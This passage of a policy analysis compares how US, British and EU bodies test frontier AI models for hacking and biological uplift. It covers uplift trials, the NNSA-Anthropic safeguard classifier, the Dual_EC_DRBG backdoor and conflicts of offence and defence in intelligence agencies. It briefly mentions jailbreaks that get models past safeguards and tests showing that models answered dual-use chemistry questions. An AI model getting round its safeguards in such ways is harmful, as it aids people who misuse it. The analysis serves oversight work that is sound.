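White House adviser David Sacks argued that cutting the period from the 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 would let developers take part without delaying their releases. That may well persuade more of them to join. Thirty days is enough for dozens of automated attempts on a simulated network, but barely enough for trials with human defenders, especially if the testers receive a different checkpoint halfway through.

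Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only this section, so officials keep any powers they have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government may therefore still stop a developer from offering a model that needs no licence.

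Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, even if it could guide a novice through making a virus. Biological testing remains with the NIST centre and any specialists it can borrow. NSA's benchmark, by contrast, comes from an executive order with a deadline and has the support of several departments.

Other parts of the order cover what happens to some of the findings. Under Section 2, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse with NSA, CISA and companies that volunteer, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. CISA must also help civilian agencies, local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. All of this depends on existing appropriations, according to the Federal Register text. The Congressional Research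 Service reports that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

According to the same briefing, the scheme could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. It could also create a new danger by putting details of many companies' models in federal systems that foreign spies would like to break into. A specialist intelligence agency is probably better at guarding such material than a small office in a standards body, but it is also a more attractive target.

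The agencies appear to have met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the voluntary framework is complete and talks on the next steps have begun. The framework is meant to test models' offensive abilities before wider release. Little else is known about its terms because the government has not published it.

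### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, sits above the agencies and does not yet test models. In early October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the force, which would coordinate AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

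The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It therefore returns biology to the national agenda after the June order left it out. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

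Clayton's three vice chairs are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also covers whether the law should require such warnings. Its other subjects include standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day review, takes part from outside government.

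None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. NIST still describes its centre as industry's primary government contact for testing, but a large developer may soon have to deal with three offices. It would send a model to the centre for unclassified tests, ask NSA whether the model was covered, and report a break-in through Michael's system. In 2024 the centre was supposed to bring such information together. The Force could take over that role, although its chair's main job is to run the intelligence community.

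By early November the Force had published no findings. Most recently, on 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will work with Clayton against criminals and foreign states that misuse or compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will handle enforcement and will not assess models. Democratic critics of the Force have complained that it lacks the backing of Congress. Most of the American arrangement also lacks that backing, and one president can easily cancel another's instructions, as the fate of the 2024 memorandum shows.

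### Britain

In Britain, a civilian body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does the testing and can call on the country's intelligence service for help. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce on frontier AI and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name to stress risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute answers to Parliament through the technology department's ministers. It designs and runs its own tests for both cyber and biological risk, so Britain does not have the American gap between a well-supported cyber process and a neglected biological one.

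The institute also has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. The Associated Press reported that the NIST centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would put the British figure at around $80 million. This helps explain why so many of the published results on frontier models' cyber abilities come from London, even though most of the leading developers are American.

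UK AISI has had links with the intelligence agencies since it began as a taskforce, whose advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. When the government renamed the institute, it promised closer work with the national security community, including the NCSC. The NCSC can ask specialists elsewhere in GCHQ for advice, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre gives the institute a second point of contact.

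If UK AISI found that an unreleased model could take over a company's network, it would tell the developer first and could suggest stronger safeguards. It could also brief ministers and the NCSC. The NCSC could then write guidance, warn operators of essential services or prepare for a rise in attacks, and sector regulators could press the companies they supervise to improve their defences. These steps would help likely victims prepare, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model, because UK AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model or hold one back.

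Britain also has no public equivalent of the covered frontier model. The director of GCHQ doesn't designate models under a published scheme, and UK AISI's test results have no legal consequences, though developers may compare them with thresholds in their own safety policies. GCHQ may well assess models privately for its own purposes, but in the public arrangement it acts as an adviser. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the goodwill of developers, who cooperate because they get free, skilled testing and keep good relations with a government. A company that saw less value in either could stop.

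UK AISI is less separate from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, than it looks on an organisation chart, because it passes information for defensive reasons to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Moving the tests to a civilian department therefore determines who runs them and who usually speaks about them, but not who else in government learns the results.

### The European Union

The European Union (EU) has given its testing body more legal power than the United States or Britain has. The AI Office, which is part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the 2024 AI Act. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

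The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has it if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token of training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach.

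This threshold is public, and a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross it. But it measures the scale of training rather than the danger of the model. A large model with no hacking ability crosses it, while a smaller one that specialises in hacking might not, unless the Commission intervenes. NSA's threshold is secret and can only be applied to a working model, but it is based on cyber ability.

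The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Several leading American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to do this. The code lists cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess. Signatories normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they put the model on the market. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before then, so the EU has no pre-release licence either.

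Developers and the outside firms they hire therefore do most of the testing. The AI Office can run its own evaluation when a developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with such evaluations, which suggests it did not expect to have all the skills in house.

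If the Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither UK AISI nor the NIST centre has such powers. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, however, and a ban in Europe would not remove a model from the rest of the world or erase copies of its weights.

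The AI Office has no intelligence service to draw on. The EU's treaties leave national security solely to each member state, and the AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has a small intelligence centre, but it analyses what member states choose to send and does not collect signals intelligence. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is purely defensive. So the Office can hire people who know how to attack a network, but to learn which hostile groups would benefit most from a given model, it would have to ask a national government, which could decline.

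Member states can also do their own testing. In 2025 France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together the country's cyber defence agency, its main metrology laboratory and public research bodies under the office that coordinates national security for the prime minister. Unlike the NCSC, the French cyber defence agency is separate from the foreign intelligence service. A model could go through both a French assessment and an AI Office investigation, and France could withhold anything it considers a matter of national security.

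### Who does each task

The United States needs two columns, because NSA's process and the NIST centre's agreements run side by side.

| Task | US: covered frontier models (cyber only) | US: NIST centre's agreements | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the test | NSA, CISA and the Treasury, after consulting NIST and others | NIST centre | UK AISI | Developers, following the AI Act and the code; AI Office for its own evaluations |
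| Run it | Not specified in the order | NIST centre, with help from other agencies through TRAINS | UK AISI | Developers and their contractors; AI Office or its appointed experts when it investigates |
| Judge the threshold | Director of NSA | No government threshold in the published terms | No legal threshold; developers apply their own | The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission designates and hears objections |
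| Advise on release | Not specified; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | NIST centre gives the developer feedback | UK AISI advises the developer; NCSC advises defenders | AI Office; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
| Publish | No duty to publish; the benchmark is classified | NIST centre, though it had stopped by August 2026 | UK AISI, for many of its results | The Commission lists models with systemic risk; developers publish some summaries under the code |

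## Biological uplift and why its conflict of mandates differs

UK AISI can test whether a model can take over a company's network by building a simulated one and letting the model attack it. The nearest biological equivalent would be to have someone make a weapon, which would be dangerous and almost always illegal. Testers instead study parts of the work, use harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials, and estimate from the results how much a model would help with the whole. They need biologists rather than hackers. The argument about who should do the testing also differs, because no agency may lawfully pursue an offensive biological mission.

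### Questions, expert reviewers and trials

Expert question sets are the cheapest method. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Testers can run a test like this on each new model in an afternoon. But people who know the technical vocabulary write the questions, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

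The NIST centre helped Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, to produce a set of chemistry questions under a research agreement, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the set, DualChem, which has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Its questions are realistic and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier tests consisted mostly of openly harmful requests.

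Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risks were, and they usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. Scale's research lead had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are more informative about safeguards than about uplift, because a score of 67% means little without knowing how a novice with a search engine would do.

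Scale has not published the DualChem questions, which makes the test more trustworthy but means a private company holds the government's test questions. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. An agency that relied on DualChem would want to control who can see the questions. Scale told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

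Specialists can also question a model at length and judge whether each answer is correct, whether it leaves out something essential and whether a novice could have found the same thing in a textbook. They notice problems that a multiple-choice test would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. They may also overrate an answer by unknowingly filling its gaps from their own experience.

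In most early trials comparing people with and without a model, participants produced a written plan. In 2025 Anthropic had small groups plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and experts graded the results. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. But someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out, because laboratory work depends heavily on skills that people learn by watching and practising.

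### The laboratory trial of 2025

The largest published test of those skills is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the work didn't know which group had produced it.

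Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. They received goals but no instructions. In the main result, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points or a ratio of 0.79.

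The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times its level without them. The team had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. All of these figures were much too high, and with so few finishers the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

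A much bigger trial would help. It would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, using the standard formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Participants in the 2025 trial attended 37 sessions on average. Paying 500 people to attend that many, at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, would cost about $1.5 million, or 15% of the NIST centre's annual budget, excluding staff and laboratory costs.

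The smaller measures look more favourable to the models. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the models' favour about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that probability was 2.5%. One low probability is weak evidence when there are several tasks and two ways of counting participants. But the model group also succeeded about six days sooner at this task. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step.

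After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A weapon requires many steps, so it matters whether modest effects like this multiply across tasks. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave only 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. If the effects had multiplied across three independent steps, success at all three would have become about 2.9 times as likely. Perhaps the people whom a model helped through one task would have managed the others anyway.

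Other records suggest why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the task that depended most on such details. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models lost confidence in them, while the people without grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavy users did no better than light users at growing cells.

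This trial could lead a government to overestimate or underestimate the risk. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which may be the hardest parts for a real attacker, and it simplified some of the rest. But participants had only four hours of training in using models and couldn't work on the tasks outside their sessions. The models are also old. GPT-5 became available only in August, two weeks before the trial ended, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Five novices also completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, which is a little alarming.

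Active Site, a research organisation rather than a government agency, ran this trial. The money came from Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers set up. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design. NIST's visible contribution was a public stream of random numbers, which an independent statistician used to assign people to groups.

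### Towards a common method

Governments increasingly want such trials to guide decisions about frontier models, but there is no settled method for running them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues argue in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that randomised trials are well understood in general, but that researchers have paid too little attention to how frontier AI affects them. In Hong's trial, for example, participants received two new models partway through, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

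On 24 November 2026 the NIST centre published a first draft of guidance on method, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. The guidance is advisory, so a developer could run its trials differently or not at all. Common rules could still matter a great deal, because if a threshold didn't specify the measure, the tester could choose one that gave the preferred result. In the 2025 trial, the models gave no measurable uplift in completed sequences, but they helped with intermediate steps in every task, with an estimated probability of between 81% and 96% that the benefit was real.

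Realistic testing is harder to do safely in biology than in cyber. NIST's January 2025 draft guidelines for developers cover chemical and biological misuse in a separate appendix. In its comments on that appendix, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked NIST to discourage more strongly any test that closely matches making a dangerous, transmissible agent. Cyber testers can add machines and defenders to a simulated network to make a test more realistic, but a more realistic biological test brings testers closer to making such an agent, and an accident could spread it beyond the building.

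The Center's comments also called for tests of whether a general model could help someone misuse a specialised biological model, which can predict or generate new biological sequences and structures. A chatbot that knows little virology might still enable a novice to operate such a model, and questions that test only the chatbot's own knowledge would not detect this.

### Who has the expertise, and who fills the gap

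The relevant American expertise is spread across several departments. The Energy Department's national laboratories employ biologists with security clearances and have plenty of computing power. One of them, Los Alamos, agreed in 2024 to work with OpenAI to measure how the company's models help people in a laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security's National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies how dangerous particular biological threats would be and analyses evidence for criminal investigations. Its laboratories are built for the most dangerous pathogens. The first Trump administration proposed closing the center, but Congress kept it open.

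Health agencies know the most about legitimate biological work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, together with the Agriculture Department, regulates the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health funds much of the research that a cautious developer might accidentally block. Their scientists could judge whether a model's answer would help a terrorist or only covers what graduate students routinely ask about.

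The NIST centre has agreements with the developers and knows how to design a test, but it has had to get much of its biological expertise from elsewhere. In 2024, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it asked outsiders for methods and case studies in a notice titled *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, and said the replies might shape its biosecurity evaluations. The interagency taskforce described earlier lets it borrow specialists from other agencies.

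UK AISI runs the biological tests and can get help from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research organisation. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it named Dstl as a partner in assessing the risks of frontier AI. Dstl's scientists at Porton Down have long experience of chemical and biological defence, and they advise a civilian body that has access to the models. The United States would have a similar arrangement if the NIST centre could count on NBACC and the national laboratories.

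Because Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, no American official has been publicly instructed to set a biological threshold or decide whether a model has crossed it. If the NIST centre concluded that a model would greatly help novices in a laboratory, there would be no rule for how to respond.

Developers fill most of this gap themselves by writing their own biological thresholds, hiring virologists and paying for outside trials. UK AISI fills another part, and with its larger budget it may well give American developers their most thorough government assessment of biological risk. But developers decide both where the threshold lies and whether their own models have crossed it. They have a commercial interest in both decisions, and nobody in the American government currently has a clear duty to check them.

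### What the Biological Weapons Convention changes

An agency that both attacks and defends networks might want to keep some of what it learns about a powerful hacking model to itself, because the model could be useful in its own operations. The law removes this temptation in biology. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, member states may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. American and British law also make it a crime to develop such weapons.

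Suppose a tester finds that a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. NBACC could not lawfully use this against any foreign target, so it would gain no operational advantage by hiding the result from the developer or leaving the weakness in place. It would have good reason to want a quick repair, since its job is to protect the public from such attacks. A defence or security agency is therefore less worrying as an assessor of biological risk than a signals intelligence agency is as an assessor of cyber risk.

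The argument depends on the word "lawful". The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's sponsors, yet it ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after the treaty came into force. The Convention had no inspectorate to catch it, and still has none, because negotiations on verification collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American and British agencies operate under courts and legislatures that the Soviet programme never faced. Still, without inspections, a promise to comply is weaker protection than it first appears, particularly for foreign governments that have to rely on it.

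The treaty also permits biological agents whose type and quantity are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A defensive laboratory may grow a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine against it. Its researchers may also study what an attacker could do, which can lead them to do some of the same work an attacker would.

In September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether a small group could do so unnoticed. The Pentagon had also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that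 the treaty's ban on weapons and means of delivery has no exception for protective research, but officials pointed out that the bomb lacked essential parts.

The production plant resembles an AI uplift trial. It used harmless substitutes and tested how far people with ordinary resources could get. Hong and colleagues tested almost the same thing with novices using a chatbot. They registered their plan in advance and published the results, so a foreign government could see the experiment's purpose. If NBACC secretly ran a similar trial with real pathogens and a model without safeguards, an outsider would find it hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons programme. Other countries might feel entitled to do the same. A civilian tester that publishes its methods avoids much of this suspicion, which is a better reason for civilian leadership in biology than the fear that NBACC would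 misuse a model.

Defensive agencies also have secrets. The Department of Homeland Security classifies its detailed assessments of which biological threats are most serious, because a list of the dangers a country is least prepared for would help an attacker. A tester that used the list to design questions might have to classify the questions and then the scores. The developer could then learn that its model was dangerous but not on which topics. This secrecy serves only defence, but the developer would find it as frustrating as secrecy that protects a hacking operation.

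A biodefence agency may also have a stake in the result, because its budget depends partly on how serious the threat seems. It might lean towards overstating the risk, much as a developer might understate it. If a suspected terrorist were using a model to plan an attack, an intelligence agency might prefer to watch the conversation for a while rather than have the developer close the account. These conflicts are milder than the one in cyber, and an independent reviewer with the right clearance could check for them, but lawyers and treaties haven't removed them.

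### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are a useful test of the argument because the American agency with the expertise does have a weapons mission. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's warheads and works to stop other countries and terrorists from getting their own. On paper that is a dual mandate, but the NNSA already knows how to design a warhead, so a chatbot that could reproduce some of that knowledge would add nothing to its arsenal. An offensive agency has a motive to hide a model's discovery only when the agency didn't already know about it, as may well be the case when a model finds an unknown software flaw that the NSA could use.

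The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk in 2024. Anthropic could not simply hire experts to check its model's answers, because American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The NNSA had the knowledge to check them but no frontier model, so Anthropic put a version of Claude into a top-secret computing environment, where government specialists could question it freely.

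The two then developed a classifier, a separate program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so it didn't have to show the government its customers' messages. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests. On real conversations, the classifier also flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East.

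This safeguard helps to catch dangerous conversations, but it doesn't assess uplift, which is how much a determined person would gain from the model. Outsiders also can't check whether the list of warning signs is a good one. The division of labour did work, with the government contributing knowledge that only it could lawfully hold and the company keeping control of its model and its customers' data.

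Biology fits this pattern less well because the government has no comparable monopoly on dangerous knowledge. Most of it is in journals and textbooks or known to university scientists, whom a developer can hire. Governments have struggled to restrict even the most worrying results. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. A few months later the board changed its mind, and both journals published the studies.

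Harmless and harmful questions are also harder to separate in biology. A question about warhead design has few innocent explanations, but a question about growing a virus could come from a vaccine laboratory, and far more people work on vaccines than on warheads. Suppose that a model has a million conversations about biology, of which 10 are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 conversations, of which fewer than 10 would be dangerous. The developer could block them all, which would frustrate many biologists, or review them by hand, which would require reviewers who can tell dangerous conversations from harmless ones.

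The materials for a biological weapon are easier to obtain than those for a nuclear one. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and few countries can produce. Some pathogens occur in nature, companies sell synthetic DNA by post, and a living agent can multiply from a tiny sample. Lack of information is therefore a larger part of the barrier to making a biological weapon, which makes a model's help more worrying. Governments can also intervene when DNA is sold, by requiring suppliers to check orders and customers whatever a model has told the buyer.

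So the nuclear division of labour suits only part of biological assessment. Using open knowledge, civilian testers and developers can write most of the questions, hire most of the reviewers and run trials with harmless substitutes. Government biodefence specialists are most useful for the rest, such as checking whether a model has reproduced an unpublished result or whether its answers would solve a problem that a particular hostile group is known to have. For these checks, a civilian tester could send a small set of answers to a few cleared reviewers at NBACC or Dstl and ask for a judgement it can share with the developer.

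## Offence and defence in one agency

No treaty bans spying through computer networks the way the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, so an intelligence agency can lawfully use a newly discovered software flaw to spy.

An agency has a dual mandate when it has a duty both to attack abroad and to protect at home. At NSA and GCHQ, the same leaders are responsible for both jobs and have to choose when the two conflict. Employing skilled hackers doesn't by itself give an agency a dual mandate. CISA's testers break into federal networks with permission, and CISA gains nothing from keeping the flaws they find secret. Nor does an agency have a dual mandate just because its government has spies elsewhere, since almost every large country does.

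Combining offence and defence in one agency can cause three problems. The first is a conflict of mission, because a flaw that is useful for spying is also a danger at home. The second is a conflict of information, which arises when the agency learns something in a test and uses it elsewhere. The third is that companies and the public may lose trust in the agency, even if nobody in it has misbehaved.

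### Two agencies with the same test result

Suppose two agencies test the same unreleased model, and both see it take over a practice network through a previously unknown flaw in a popular make of office router. Agency A only defends networks, while Agency B also breaks into foreign ones.

Agency A has every reason to tell the router's maker at once, and to warn hospitals and other users when a repair is ready. Agency B has the same reasons, since its own government uses the routers too. But suppose a foreign ministry that B has been trying to get into for years also uses them. B would then gain from keeping the flaw secret if:

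V > r × H

Here V is the value of the intelligence, H is the harm if a hostile group used the flaw at home, and r is the chance that this happens before somebody repairs it. For A, V is zero, so it should report any flaw that could do harm. For B, if V is 10 and H is 200 in the same units, the break-even chance is 5%, so B should keep the flaw if its analysts put r at 3% and report it if they put r at 8%. This conflict of mission can arise even when everyone is honest, because reasonable people can disagree about whether r is 3% or 8%, and those who want access to the ministry may well prefer the lower figure.

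Even if B reports the flaw the same day, it still has the transcript of how the model broke in. Its hackers could use the technique against foreign routers before the owners install the fix, and they might also learn how the developer's safeguards work. The developer supplied the model for a safety test and might object to this. The same problem could arise if A passed its transcripts to B, so having a separate tester solves it only if rules also limit what that tester can share.

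Finally, suppose B reports the flaw, deletes the transcript and tells its hackers nothing. The router's maker can't see what happens inside B, so it can't rule out that B found two flaws and reported only the less useful one. Even though B did nothing wrong, the maker might stop showing it unreleased software, and the model's developer might supply a weaker version for the next test. To keep their cooperation, B would need to have its conduct checked by someone outsiders trust.

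### The Computer Security Act and Dual_EC_DRBG

Americans have argued about the dual mandate since at least 1984, when a directive from President Reagan gave NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including many that held no classified information. Members of Congress did not want a military spy agency to control civilian systems. Through the Computer Security Act of 1987, they gave the job of writing security standards for unclassified federal computers to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year. NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. The Act also required the Bureau to draw on NSA's technical advice where appropriate, which was sensible because NSA employed far more cryptographers.

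NIST's reliance on that advice later badly damaged its reputation. In 2006 it published a standard containing four methods of generating random numbers, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from NSA. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict them may be able to read the encrypted messages.

The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add together and multiply by whole numbers. At each step it does two calculations, where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

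output = x(s × Q), with 16 bits removed

next s = x(s × P)

If nobody knows how P and Q are related, nobody can feasibly work out the next s from the output. But suppose whoever chose the points picked a secret number d and set P = d × Q. That person can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point s × Q. Multiplying that point by d gives d × s × Q, which equals s × P. That gives them the next s, so they can predict all of the generator's later output.

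Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, though they didn't claim that anyone had d. NIST left the method in its standard. The security company RSA made it the default in BSAFE, a software library that many encryption products used, according to Threatpost.

In September 2013, documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that NSA had sabotaged the method. One described how NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard, according to the Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*. NIST soon advised people to stop using the method, and in April 2014 it removed the method from a draft of the revised standard, according to Nextgov's 2014 article of the same title. The final version in 2015 also left it out. Nobody has publicly proved that NSA holds d.

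Others could also exploit the design. Juniper Networks' firewalls used a version of the generator with a different Q. In 2015 the company found unauthorised code in its software, and researchers determined that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another in 2012. Whoever chose the new Q could probably read traffic the firewalls were meant to protect.

NIST reviewed how it develops standards and asked its main outside advisory committee to examine its cryptographic work. In 2014 the committee's experts recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers. They thought NIST could keep asking NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject it.

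Opponents of the dual mandate cite Dual_EC_DRBG as proof that a spying agency will corrupt defensive work. Supporters can reply that NIST, a civilian body, had formally been in charge for 18 years. I think each side is right about part of the failure, because NSA appears to have had the motive and NIST lacked either the expertise or the will to refuse.

The same could happen to a civilian tester that borrows specialists from NSA, as the NIST centre can, if its own staff can't check the specialists' work.

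The leak also hurt people at NSA who had only worked on defence. Curtis Dukes, who ran its defensive arm, told FCW (2016), a magazine about government technology, that NSA "does not intentionally weaken cryptographic standards" and that his staff depended heavily on commercial standards. But he admitted that companies struggled to separate NSA's defensive mission from its offensive one, "so they tend to brand us as NSA".

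### The Review Group and the 2016 merger

After the leaks, President Obama asked five outside experts, the President's Review Group, to review American surveillance. In December 2013 they advised him to take the defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, out of NSA, reasoning that it did no foreign intelligence work. Their proposal, reproduced in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016), was to make it a separate agency within the Defense Department that reported to the cyber policy staff of the secretary's office. The secretary of defense would still have been responsible for both spying and protection, but would have heard from two agency heads instead of one.

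The group also wanted different people to lead NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. The NSA director had led both since Cyber Command began in 2010. The White House rejected the idea days before the group delivered its report. A spokeswoman said a single leader was the most effective way to carry out both agencies' missions, according to Design World. Common Dreams' opinion piece *President Obama's NSA Review Group Is Typical Administration Whitewash* (2013) objected that someone in charge of both spying and attack would value the security holes that make them easier, leaving no powerful official to argue for closing those holes. It was also doubtful about moving the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security, which it considered a weak bureaucracy.

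NSA instead announced in February 2016 that it would merge its defensive directorate with the much larger Signals Intelligence Directorate in a new Directorate of Operations. NSA's leaders argued that the two sides studied the same technology and would work faster together. The emptywheel post objected that the merger would commit the country to a particular approach to cybersecurity, mostly in secret and with little review outside the intelligence committees.

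In October 2019 NSA partly reversed the merger by setting up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defence its own leadership again, though still under the NSA director. Three months later NSA publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates. This is some evidence that a joint agency can change its habits without splitting up, although NSA chose which disclosure to publicise.

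### The vulnerabilities equities process

The American government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose a zero-day so that it can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it for purposes such as spying. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The government created the process in 2010, and the White House set out the current public rules in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). These rules give priority to disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

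Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce departments. NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through the Justice Department. An official of the National Security Council, which advises the president, directs the process.

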